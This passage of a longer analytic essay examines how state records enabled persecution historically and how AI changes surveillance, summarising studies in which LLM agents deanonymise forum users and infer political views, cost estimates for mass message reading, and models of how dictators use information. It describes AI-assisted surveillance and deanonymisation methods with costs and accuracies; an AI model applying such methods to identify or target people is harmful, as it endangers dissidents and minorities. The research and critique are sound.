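| Records on named people | Summons and arrest | The Dutch register |
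| Staff and expertise | Better use of all the others | Dedrick's posting to San Francisco |

Confidentiality laws mostly protect the third kind, but the American case shows that the second kind can do nearly as much harm when the victims live close together.

Records that served persecution often had a benign use as well. In the nineteenth century, treaties between the United States and Native American nations provided for censuses both to divide land and payments fairly and to help remove the people counted from their homes. By 1884 the army was making each man on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona wear a numbered brass tag that matched an entry in a book of names. An officer investigating deer poachers walked down a line of men and picked out the ones he wanted by their tags alone.

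Seltzer and Anderson also asked why officials helped. In the twentieth-century cases, ideology, patriotism and fear seemed to matter less than professional zeal and the chance to expand an agency. Lentz is a clear example, a skilled administrator who wanted a perfect system and found that the occupiers would let him build it. Seltzer and Anderson put René Carmille, the head of the French statistical service, in the same group because he proposed large new data collections under the occupation. That classification is doubtful because Carmille also worked for the resistance. He died in Dachau in 1945.

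The surest safeguard, in their view, is not to collect the dangerous fact. After the war the Netherlands removed religion from its census and its population register. But nobody knows in advance which fact will become dangerous, and some minorities want governments to count them so that discrimination is visible. The safeguard also assumes that officials cannot work out the missing fact from other records. A 1978 French law addressed that risk by banning computer files that revealed people's racial origins or opinions, even indirectly.

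Keeping files apart can protect the people recorded in them. In one survey, researchers stored the answers in one file and the names in another, and kept the only key linking the two in a foreign country, beyond the reach of their own courts. An occupying army would find this harder to undo than a law. Records can also help victims after persecution. Prosecutors used population statistics at the trials of Nazi war criminals and at the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

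### Selection bias and killings that needed few files

Seltzer and Anderson admit that their cases may not be representative. They began with atrocities and looked back for records, and adding more cases chosen this way would not fix the problem. Nearly every modern state keeps records, so an investigator of a massacre will usually find some, whether or not they contributed to it. The method also leaves out registers that nobody abused. Case histories can therefore show how a register makes persecution easier, but not how often it does.

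Some of the worst killings of the last century were carried out with hardly any files. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities in April 1975 and treated all their residents as suspect. They looked for officials of the old government, teachers and other educated people, and identified many of them by their speech or soft hands, or by making them write their life stories. The regime kept careful records at its main prison, S-21, including photographs and thousands of confessions, but made them after the arrests. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units and their local helpers shot well over a million Jews, usually after ordering whole communities to assemble or asking neighbours who was Jewish.

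Seltzer and Anderson write that many large-scale abuses need data in order to "define, find, and attack an initially dispersed target population". Dutch Jews were such a population, since they lived among other people, often looked like them and spoke the same language. The Jews of a small town in eastern Poland, or the former residents of Phnom Penh, were much easier to pick out without records. These cases suggest that records would do the most damage in large, mobile and integrated societies like most rich democracies today, where neighbours don't know one another well enough to identify the targets themselves.

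The evidence suggests that registers made persecution more severe, although nobody can reliably estimate by how much. Registers let persecutors find people sooner and with fewer police, which left victims less time to hide. If registration accounted for even a fifth of the difference between the Dutch and Belgian death rates, it led to about 10,000 deaths in the Netherlands.

Historians cannot learn from these cases whether access to state files ever helped a party take power, because each case begins with a government that already had both the power and the wish to persecute. Germany took its first Nazi census in June 1933, five months after Hitler became chancellor. The Dutch register did not cause the German invasion, and Rwanda's Hutu-led governments had been in power for three decades by the time of the genocide. To answer the question, historians would have to compare movements that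 had such files when they tried to seize power with movements that did not, including those that failed.

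## Experiments and cost estimates on what AI adds to stored records

Officials who used records for persecution in the last century mostly looked people up by hand. According to Premise 3 of the track-record argument, AI surveillance is the same activity, only faster and cheaper. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI models link and analyse records, so one can now compare them with the clerks, detectives and older software that did this work before.

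### What limited paper files

The Okhrana, the secret police of the last Russian tsars, tried to do on paper much of what governments now do with computers. Arendt repeats a report that it gave each suspect a large card with his name in a red circle at the centre. Smaller red circles stood for his political friends, green ones for his other acquaintances, and brown ones for friends of friends he didn't know. Lines between the circles showed who knew whom. She thought that only the size of the card limited this method. In theory, she wrote, one gigantic sheet could show "the relations and cross-relationships of the entire population", and the totalitarian police dreamed of having such a map.

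Besides the size of the card, the work of drawing and updating the map was a limit. If each of East Germany's 16 million people had 150 acquaintances, the map would have needed about 1.2 billion lines, and clerks would have had to redraw it whenever people met, moved or fell out. A list of 1.2 billion pairs now fits on a memory stick, and phone companies update something close to it automatically. Arendt's map therefore became possible some time before today's AI models existed.

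Victor Serge, a revolutionary who wrote about the Okhrana's methods, describes a cabinet of drawers built by Zybin, one of its codebreakers. In it Zybin could look up every Russian town with a St Alexander Street, the real names and pseudonyms of suspects across the empire, and lists of students, sailors and officers. The cabinet was useful because he had guessed in advance what he would want to find, since a clerk can search a card index quickly only in the order it was sorted.

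The Stasi had far more staff. The Stasi Records Archive counts 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, together about one for every 59 residents. The Irish Times' *Sour smell lingers in archive of ‘sword and shield’ Stasi* reports that 41 million index cards gave access to the files and linked real identities to cover names. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* reports that the surviving files fill 111 kilometres of shelves. About 51 kilometres came from the central archive, which had indexed them by person. The other 60 or so were in the offices of working units, mostly in disorder, though some of that may date from the Stasi's last weeks, when officers were destroying what they could.

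If a metre of shelf holds 8,000 pages and a page takes two minutes to read, the Stasi's full-time employees could have read the whole archive in about 325 hours each, or eight weeks of ordinary work. But they couldn't combine what they had read. An officer in Rostock who read about a man's cousin had no way of knowing that a colleague in Dresden had just opened a letter from her, unless somebody had made the right index card.

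Neither police force's files saved the government it served, in 1917 or in 1989.

### Cheaper inferences and new ones

Garfinkel worried about AI because it makes known inferences cheaper and new ones possible. Working out who wrote an anonymous letter is a known inference, which might take a detective a week and a model a dollar's worth of computing. An inference is new if no detective could have drawn it from the same evidence. Garfinkel's example was a model that needed about 300 of a person's Facebook likes to predict their score on a personality test about as well as their spouse could. The spouse had known the person for years, and a stranger given only the likes would have done much worse.

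Only the new inferences clearly contradict premise 3. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers have to compare a model with skilled people who have the same data, but many studies compare it only with older software.

### Linking records without names

Long before language models, researchers showed that a record without a name can still identify one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and sex was unique for 87 per cent of Americans. Rough arithmetic shows why. An average ZIP code had about 8,500 residents, and a span of eighty years contains about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex. On average, a resident shares a combination with about 0.15 others in the ZIP code, so the chance of sharing it with nobody is e^(−0.15), or about 86 per cent. Many Americans live in larger ZIP codes, where a smaller share of residents are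 unique, and Philippe Golle later put the national figure nearer 63 per cent.

Location data is even more revealing. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and his colleagues found in 2013 that four times and locations were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

Identifying someone who has been singled out still requires a second file with names in it. A company may not have such a file, but a state with a population register does. When a Danish office removes the names from a research file, it therefore protects people much better from outsiders than from a government willing to break its own rules.

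Older methods of linking records needed tidy data, such as dates, ratings or coordinates. Most of what people write about themselves is not tidy, which long protected those who posted under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, remove that protection. "Deanonymisation" means working out who is behind a nameless or pseudonymous record. In most of their tests, the researchers knew the answer and hid it from the model so they could score its guesses. They report *recall*, the share of findable people whom the system correctly identified, and *precision*, the share of its guesses that were right. A system can raise its precision by guessing only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

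Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before asking the agent who each user was. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and was wrong about 25. It declined to guess in nearly all the other cases, so 90 per cent of its guesses were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

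The agent did less well on people who had not openly identified themselves. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. They think it identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, but they had to judge the matches by hand and cannot be sure.

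They also ran larger tests with a fixed pool of accounts to search. The last column below shows the results of an older method, adapted from one that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Task | Accounts in the pool | Found at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier posts to later ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0 |
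| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to those in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The figure for films is low because the researchers gave the system almost nothing except opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who have written a lot are much easier to find. At the looser standard of 90 per cent precision, the system found 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

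A government would often have to search a far larger pool. At 90 per cent precision, the system matched 68 per cent of the LinkedIn profiles when there were 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent when there were 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extend that trend to estimate about 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for 100 million, but nobody has tested the system on pools close to that size.

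The tests probably overstate the system's ability in other ways too. People who link their accounts in public care less about hiding than a dissident does, and they may leave more clues. Some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts may also have been in the models' training data. Redaction can still work. Nyffenegger and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. However, newer models have since overtaken the ones Lermen and colleagues used, and letting those same models reason for longer improved the results.

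Under Garfinkel's distinction, these are mostly cheaper inferences. Lermen and colleagues say that their models rely on clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that what has changed is the cost. But the models differ from older software in more than cost, because that software identified almost nobody. Until recently, a state could identify pseudonymous writers only by having detectives investigate them one at a time.

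Within its own borders, a government can often identify a user without AI by ordering a website or phone company to name them. Matching by text therefore adds most to its power where such orders have no force, for example against exiles, users of foreign websites, and people who wrote years ago on a site that has since closed.

### Inferring traits and opinions

Arendt contrasted the map of relationships with an older police dream of finding out what people think. She dismissed the lie detector, which she thought could measure little more than whether someone was nervous, and said the older dream was impossible. Several groups of researchers have now measured how close language models come to achieving it.

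*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of whether language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text. According to *SPARC* (2026), the study used 520 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled by hand for eight attributes. The best model agreed with the labels about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Because the labels came from people who had read the profiles, the test could show that a model matches human readers, but not that it can infer things they would miss.

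Political opinion matters more to a repressive government than income or age. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what people wrote about other subjects. The study covered 3,511 members of a debating website who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in one party's forum. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Guessing would score about 0.5 here.

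OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on the debating site from non-political posts. It scored only 0.61 when it judged a Reddit user by comments in a single non-political forum, so most of its success came from combining many weak hints. Writing about religion, science and health revealed more than writing about sport, music or fashion. The revealing words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

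Five people who classified a sample of the same Reddit users were right 85 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92 per cent of the time. The researchers used them to check the labels, so comparing their accuracy with the model's is rough, but it gives no sign that the model detected more than people could. The task was also easier than the one secret police would face. Half the users belonged to each party, and those on Reddit were partisans whose comments fellow partisans had approved of. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

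*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) comes closer to showing a new inference. It tested what models can work out about people from the ads they see online. Companies choose those ads partly based on what they already know about each person.

| Trait | Best model | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 51% | 34% |
| Employment | 53% | 38% |
| Preferred party | 32% | 25% |

The model beat the human judges on all three traits, so it found patterns in the advertisements that they had missed. It still guessed the wrong party in two cases out of three. A court could not convict anyone on such guesses, but an insurer could make money from them, because it needs only to be right slightly more often than its rivals.

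A more recent test found that AI added even less. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) compared models' guesses about people who had written posts with the results of always naming the most common category. For most traits the models did no better, and for the rest their advantage was modest. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, got the writer's race right 79 per cent of the time, but 79 per cent of the writers were white, so always answering "white" would have done as well.

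These results conflict less than they seem to, because models can infer a good deal from a long history of posts but rather little from a short text. Accuracy figures also mean very little unless the reader knows how common each answer was, and a supplier selling a system to a police force has a strong incentive to leave that out.

*Beyond PII* (2025) points out that models can draw similar conclusions from pictures. The best-known measurement dates from 2021, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a facial recognition program could tell which of two people was liberal and which conservative 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for human judges. Age, sex and ethnicity explained only a little of this, though grooming, expression and the angle of the photograph may explain some of the rest. A stranger could hardly have made this inference unaided, so it counts as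 new in Garfinkel's sense. But the program was wrong more than a quarter of the time when choosing between one liberal and one conservative, and it will be wrong more often in a crowd.

None of these studies measured whether somebody would join a protest or hide a fugitive, which is what a secret police most wants to know. Their subjects also wrote and posed freely, whereas people under a dictatorship often hide their opinions. Most of the research uses written posts, and *SPARC* notes that researchers had not explored what transcribed speech reveals, although a government that taps phones gets transcripts.

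### Prices per hour of tracking

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had put a GPS device on a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Five of the nine justices wrote that tracking for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but did not say where the limit was. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", since following someone for a month took a large team. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated the dollar value of that practical protection.

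An FBI agent costs an estimated $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars, which comes to $275 an hour with fuel. A "beeper", a radio transmitter from the 1970s and 1980s, reduces the team to two agents in one car, but they still have to follow the suspect. With GPS, agents only have to attach the device and remove it.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
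|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents with a beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the network, dearest company | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from the network, cheapest company | $0.04 | $30 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. Under this rule, beepers would not violate privacy, since they reduced the cost by a factor of less than three, but GPS would, since it is about 300 times cheaper than a beeper. The rule specifies how much cheaper an old activity has to become before it is no longer the same activity, which premise 3 leaves vague.

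The largest fall in these prices came before language models, which is more evidence that AI is only the latest of several sharp changes. But Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of collecting a suspect's locations, not the cost of reviewing them afterwards. That omission hardly matters for one suspect, but reviewing the data is most of the work when the target is a whole city, and AI makes this work cheaper.

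China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier and Penney's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. If a guard could watch fifty screens at once, and each post needed about four guards to cover the whole week, watching every camera would take around 50 million people, or roughly one in fifteen of the country's workers. Without software, most of those cameras can only provide recordings to check after something has happened.

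The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing about inventions that might one day let a single person destroy a city, imagined fitting every human being with a "freedom tag" that transmits sound and video for computers to check. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a post on a mailing list for futurists, reports his estimate that at $140 a tag this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output. The estimate is about right, since tags for the 7.7 billion people alive when he published the paper in 2019 would cost $1.1 trillion, which was slightly more than 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and slightly less after adjusting for local prices. This suggests that the cost would not stop a government from trying the scheme. Bostrom did not recommend it, and warned that it could protect despots from rebellion.

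### Reading a year of messages from a million people

To see what happens to the cost of analysis, suppose a government has already collected a year of text messages from a million people and wants to know what the messages contain. The figures below are assumed round numbers, except for the hourly cost of an agent, which comes from Bankston and Soltani.

1. Each person sends and receives 50 messages a day of ten words each, or 182,500 words a year.
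2. A human reader manages 240 words a minute, so one person's messages take 12.7 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $634.
3. A model processes text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word, so one person's messages come to about 243,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is 24 cents.

The third assumption covers little more than reading. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost more, at $1 to $4 per profile, because it also searched the web and weighed the evidence. That price is probably a better guide to what a proper investigation would cost.

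| Reader | Cost per person | Cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | $634 | $634 million |
| Model, at the price Lermen and colleagues paid per profile | $1 to $4 | $1 million to $4 million |
| Model, at $1 per million tokens | $0.24 | $243,000 |

The model is at least 150 times cheaper than the human readers, and perhaps 2,600 times cheaper. Many governments pay their police much less than the FBI does, but even at $5 an hour the human readers would cost $63 million, about sixteen times the highest estimate for the model. By Bankston and Soltani's rule, this is a change in kind even in a poor country.

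The human version needs about 7,000 full-time readers per million people. The Stasi had about 5,500 full-time employees per million, so East Germany could nearly have staffed it if those employees had done nothing else. Few other governments have been willing to employ a secret police on that scale, but a provincial police chief could afford a budget of $4 million. The lower cost may do more to increase the number of governments, and of officials within each government, who can do this than to extend what the most determined police state could achieve.

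At the same assumed price, a model could read the whole Stasi archive for about $355,000, if each page has 300 words. Scanning the paper first, at five cents a page, would cost about $44 million. Governments today avoid that expense because most of their records are digital from the start.

The example leaves out several things that would remain expensive. Many messaging services encrypt what people send, so a government has to break into phones or force companies to cooperate before a model can read the messages. Stasi informers also reported spoken conversations, and a model can replace informers only to the extent that people now type what they used to say aloud. Somebody also still has to act on what the model finds. But a government that needs fewer readers has fewer people who might refuse or leak, as some Paris policemen did before the round-up of July 1942.

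### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

Suppose next that the government wants the model to pick out dissidents. Of the million people, 1,000 are dissidents, and the model correctly classifies 99 per cent of dissidents and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 dissidents, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 others, which is 9,990 people. Of the 10,980 people on the list, 91 per cent are not dissidents.

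In general, if a share p of the population belongs to the group and the model is right with probability a in either case, the share of flagged people who really belong to it is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

The result depends heavily on how rare the group is.

| Share of the population | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the list that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
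| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

No study of trait inference has reported accuracy close to 99 per cent on a question like this. At 80 per cent, the model would flag about 200,000 people, of whom only 800, or one in 250, would be dissidents.

The rarity of matches also weakens one of the more alarming results in Lermen and colleagues' study. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could find 9 per cent of those matches with 90 per cent precision. That precision would require wrong guesses on fewer than about one in a million accounts that have no match, but the researchers tested the system on only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no mistakes in that test, its error rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent, and at that rate about 98 of every 100 guesses would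 be wrong.

A government can shorten the list by testing the people on it again. If the second test is also 99 per cent accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it keeps 980 of the 990 dissidents and only about 100 of the innocent people, so 91 per cent of the new list is correct. Independent errors are hard to achieve, because a second model that reads the same messages will tend to misread the same jokes. But linked records can supply separate evidence, such as who travelled to a demonstration, and low prices make it practical to check everybody twice. False alarms are therefore a weaker safeguard once a state has linked its records.

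Where the law works, false positives are a strong safeguard because they give the government a reason to limit or abandon the system. A judge should refuse to let police search 10,980 homes when 91 per cent of the residents have done nothing, even if dissent were a crime. Investigating each person for twenty hours at $50 an hour would cost about $11 million, more than the AI's reading of the records cost. People wrongly accused can also sue, complain to newspapers and vote.

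A government that doesn't care about errors can arrest everyone on the list. It would then imprison 1.1 per cent of the population and catch 99 per cent of the dissidents, which a ruthless ruler might find acceptable. Arendt describes how the Soviet police deported a set percentage of the population, which varied by province. Actual opponents counted towards the quota, and the police chose others at random to fill it. "The innocent and the guilty are equally undesirable," she writes. Even if nine out of ten people flagged by a classifier are not dissidents, it is still far more accurate than a quota filled this way.

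Lawful governments can also lose their scruples when frightened enough. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few cities with nuclear weapons, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is almost exactly the ratio in the top row of the table.

Errors harm even a tyrant, however. A ruler who imprisons loyal people loses their work and makes enemies of their families, and if obedience no longer protects anyone, people have less reason to obey. Arendt thought that totalitarian regimes become this arbitrary only late. While they are still fighting for power, they go after people they have some reason to suspect of opposition. A new ruler with many rivals and few reliable policemen has the most use for an accurate list of opponents, so better inference may matter more for consolidating power than for the terror that follows.

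The last row of the table covers a religious or ethnic minority that makes up a twentieth of the population. Such a group is much easier to pick out than a handful of dissidents, because false alarms no longer vastly outnumber correct results. The post-war Dutch decision to stop recording religion protects people only as long as officials can't infer the missing entry. In the 2026 test, Claude did no better on race than someone who always answered "white", which suggests that a few posts are not enough to infer such traits. But a government would have much more information, including surnames, birthplaces, family ties, and phone location records for Friday afternoons, Saturday mornings or Sundays.

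## Theoretical models of what information does for a dictator

Analyzing records is useful to a ruler only if the records reflect what people think and do, and people who fear the ruler have good reason to hide both. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that many people assume AI helps autocracies more than democracies, because no oversight restricts how autocracies use it. Several economists and political scientists have developed theories in which more data gives a dictator little extra control, or misleads him. Other theories support the assumption. Nearly all the theories on both sides start with a dictator already in power, so they concern how severe and durable a dictatorship is much more than how it begins.

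### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe opens *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) with the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and some of their delegates begged him to sing and applauded wildly. Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. He could not have known whether the applause was sincere, because people who hated his singing had as much reason to clap as people who loved it.

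Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid", because frightened subjects hide their discontent. Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist ruler, was visibly shocked when a crowd that his own officials had assembled jeered him in December 1989, and he was dead within four days.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's argument into a game between a ruler and an opposition:

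1. The ruler is either popular or unpopular. Neither side knows which, and both put the chance that he is popular at p.
2. Both sides see whether the public appears to support him. The public always cheers a popular ruler. It cheers an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression.
3. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising keeps him in power but has a cost, which is lower in a more repressive regime because the forces are already on the payroll.
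4. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, at a cost of k. It wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

Holding power is worth 1 to either side. If the public openly shows discontent, the ruler knows he is unpopular and mobilises. If it cheers, the chance that he is really popular is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler if it puts the chance that he is unpopular above k. The table shows what happens after the public has cheered, using invented values of 0.4 for p and 0.3 for k.

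| Repression | Chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler | Cost of mobilising | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.8 | 87% | The opposition believes the cheers, and the ruler is safe without mobilising |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | 57% | The ruler trusts the cheers, the opposition doesn't, and he falls 43% of the time |
| High | 90% | 0.2 | 43% | The ruler always mobilises and always survives |

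In this model, the most repressive ruler knows the least about his popularity but keeps power by always repressing as if he faced an emergency. Wintrobe's conclusion holds only for moderately repressive rulers. Gehlbach and colleagues treat Ceauşescu's fall as a case in which such a ruler gambled and lost, although few Romanians would have described his rule as moderately repressive.

The model also assumes that the ruler and the opposition have the same information. Surveillance changes this if only the ruler sees the results. If he secretly learns whether he is popular, and mobilises only when he isn't, his expected payoff rises from 0.57 to 0.79 in the medium case and from 0.80 to 0.89 in the high case. Accurate private information is therefore worth most to a ruler who is not yet repressive enough to rely on force alone.

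A ruler can also reassure himself and discourage opponents by holding elections that he manages but does not completely fake. The published version, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), adds that such methods can allow more repression.

### Preference falsification and surprise revolts

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. Preference falsification means hiding one's real opinions and professing approved ones out of fear. In his model, a person who speaks in public weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying about their beliefs. Opposition becomes safer as more people join it, so each person has a point at which they will stop pretending.

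A small invented example shows how much can depend on one person. Two towns have ten residents each, and each resident will join a protest only once a particular number of others are already protesting.

| Town | Others needed before each resident joins | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In Town A one resident protests and nobody follows. In Town B the first protester brings out a second, who brings out a third, until everyone is in the street. The only difference is that one resident of Town B is slightly braver. A survey would show almost the same average discontent in both towns, even if everyone answered honestly.

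Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the shift in public support that a revolt would produce minus the push needed to start it, both expressed as shares of the largest possible shift. In one of his cases, a revolt begins only once people come to expect that half the population backs the opposition, and public support for the opposition then reaches 80 per cent, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another case, an expectation of 20 per cent is enough and support reaches 100 per cent, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The opposition has no public support before the revolt in either case, so both countries look equally calm.

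Kuran's evidence is a set of failed predictions. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. These cases fit the theory, but Kuran chose them because they were surprises, and there is no similar record of countries where hidden discontent never erupted.

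Kuran also uses the model to explain why new revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders remember how quickly the last regime's support vanished and fear that any opposition they tolerate will grow just as fast.

The same example shows what a ruler could gain from information about individuals. If the police in Town B arrest the resident who would join only after three others, the protest stops at three people. Arresting any other resident also breaks the chain, provided the arrest doesn't make anyone else angrier. The ruler needs to know who would join and when, which he can't learn from averages.

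### Coercion and volunteered information

Coercion and information trade off against each other, according to an older claim that *Authoritarian Surveillance* (Volinz, 2025) traces to the political scientist David Apter in 1965. Citizens of a liberal state make demands and explain themselves to officials, so the government learns a great deal without spying. People under a repressive government have less reason to tell it anything, so it has to rely on informants and monitoring.

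Volinz calls this claim "incomplete at best" because intrusive monitoring and intimidation are now common in nominally liberal democracies too. But that objection does not apply to Apter's mechanism, since a democracy may spy on its citizens and still receive far more voluntary information than a dictatorship does.

### The authoritarian data problem

An AI system that censors posts has to learn from examples of forbidden speech, and people who fear punishment write fewer of them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he writes that "the more repression there is, the less information there will be" in the training data. He called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

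In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes an experiment in which Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. AI trained to censor became less accurate as existing repression increased. Accuracy fell further in political crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

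Yang concludes that repression limits how useful AI is for control, and that free countries reduce this limit by supplying uncensored data. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) add that data also flows the other way, so censorship and propaganda can influence AI built in democracies. Farrell admits that data from abroad helps only imperfectly, because uncensored Chinese speakers overseas do not discuss the same things in the same way as people in China would if they were free. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), users in repressive countries also keep inventing puns, euphemisms and soundalike words to get past the filters.

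The experiment is good evidence about censorship software but covers only part of what a police state does. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found a notable gap between automated and human censorship decisions in China, but concluded that the automated system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A system that misses a pun may still record who shared it. Newer language models also learn from text from around the world, so they may already include much of the foreign data that Yang had to add. Yang argues in his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, that authoritarian politics both enhances and constrains AI's use for repression.

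A commenter on Farrell's post doubts that accurate data matters so much, pointing out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and survived for decades while relying on reports from local officials and informers.

If free speech produces the best training data, as Yang argues, a ruler who has just taken over a democracy inherits years of it, including posts by people who did not know they would need to be careful. His data would get worse as people learned to censor themselves. The authoritarian data problem is therefore smallest while he is consolidating power, when he most needs to identify his rivals.

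### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better data would not remove what they call the "calibration dilemma". Any system that estimates how dangerous people are needs a threshold above which the police act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment provokes a backlash. A high threshold spares the innocent but lets opponents organise.

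The invented figures below are for a million people, of whom 1,000 are real opponents.

| Threshold | Opponents missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 99,900 |
| Middle | 200 | 19,980 |
| High | 500 | 1,998 |

The best threshold depends on how much each error harms the ruler. If a wrongful arrest does him harm B and a missed opponent does him harm L, he should act against anyone whose probability of being an opponent is above B / (B + L). The threshold is 50 per cent if he considers the two errors equally bad, and about 1 per cent if he considers a missed opponent a hundred times worse.

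Anastasopoulos and Lian take their evidence from China. Since March 2022, its internet regulator has required major platforms to file details of recommendation systems that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and large changes can trigger a security review. Superiors judge local officials on stability, which gives those officials strong incentives to prevent protests and manipulate the figures. When heavy-handed controls cause anger, Beijing loosens them. The result is "threshold whiplash", a cycle of tightening and sudden relaxation. Their main example is the end of the zero-COVID policy. After nearly three years of strict lockdowns, protests broke out across China in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation.

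Zero-COVID shows that a government can provoke a backlash by controlling too many people, but it is much weaker evidence about AI thresholds. Many lockdowns confined whole buildings or districts as a deliberate policy, not because software had mistaken the residents for dissidents, and the party stayed in power.

A better model can also make the dilemma much less serious without removing it. If the model missed only 50 opponents and wrongly flagged only 1,998 people, the ruler would still have to choose a threshold, but he would have far less to lose from either kind of error.

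Even an inaccurate system can keep people obedient if they believe it works. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the University of Georgia's summary of the article, calls this the "panopticon bluff", after an imagined prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian want democracy campaigners to expose the bluff. Kuran's model suggests why that might work, since people decide whether to protest partly based on what they expect to happen to them and how many others they expect to join. It also suggests that honest warnings about powerful surveillance could help a dictator by discouraging protest.

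### AI that confirms a ruler's errors

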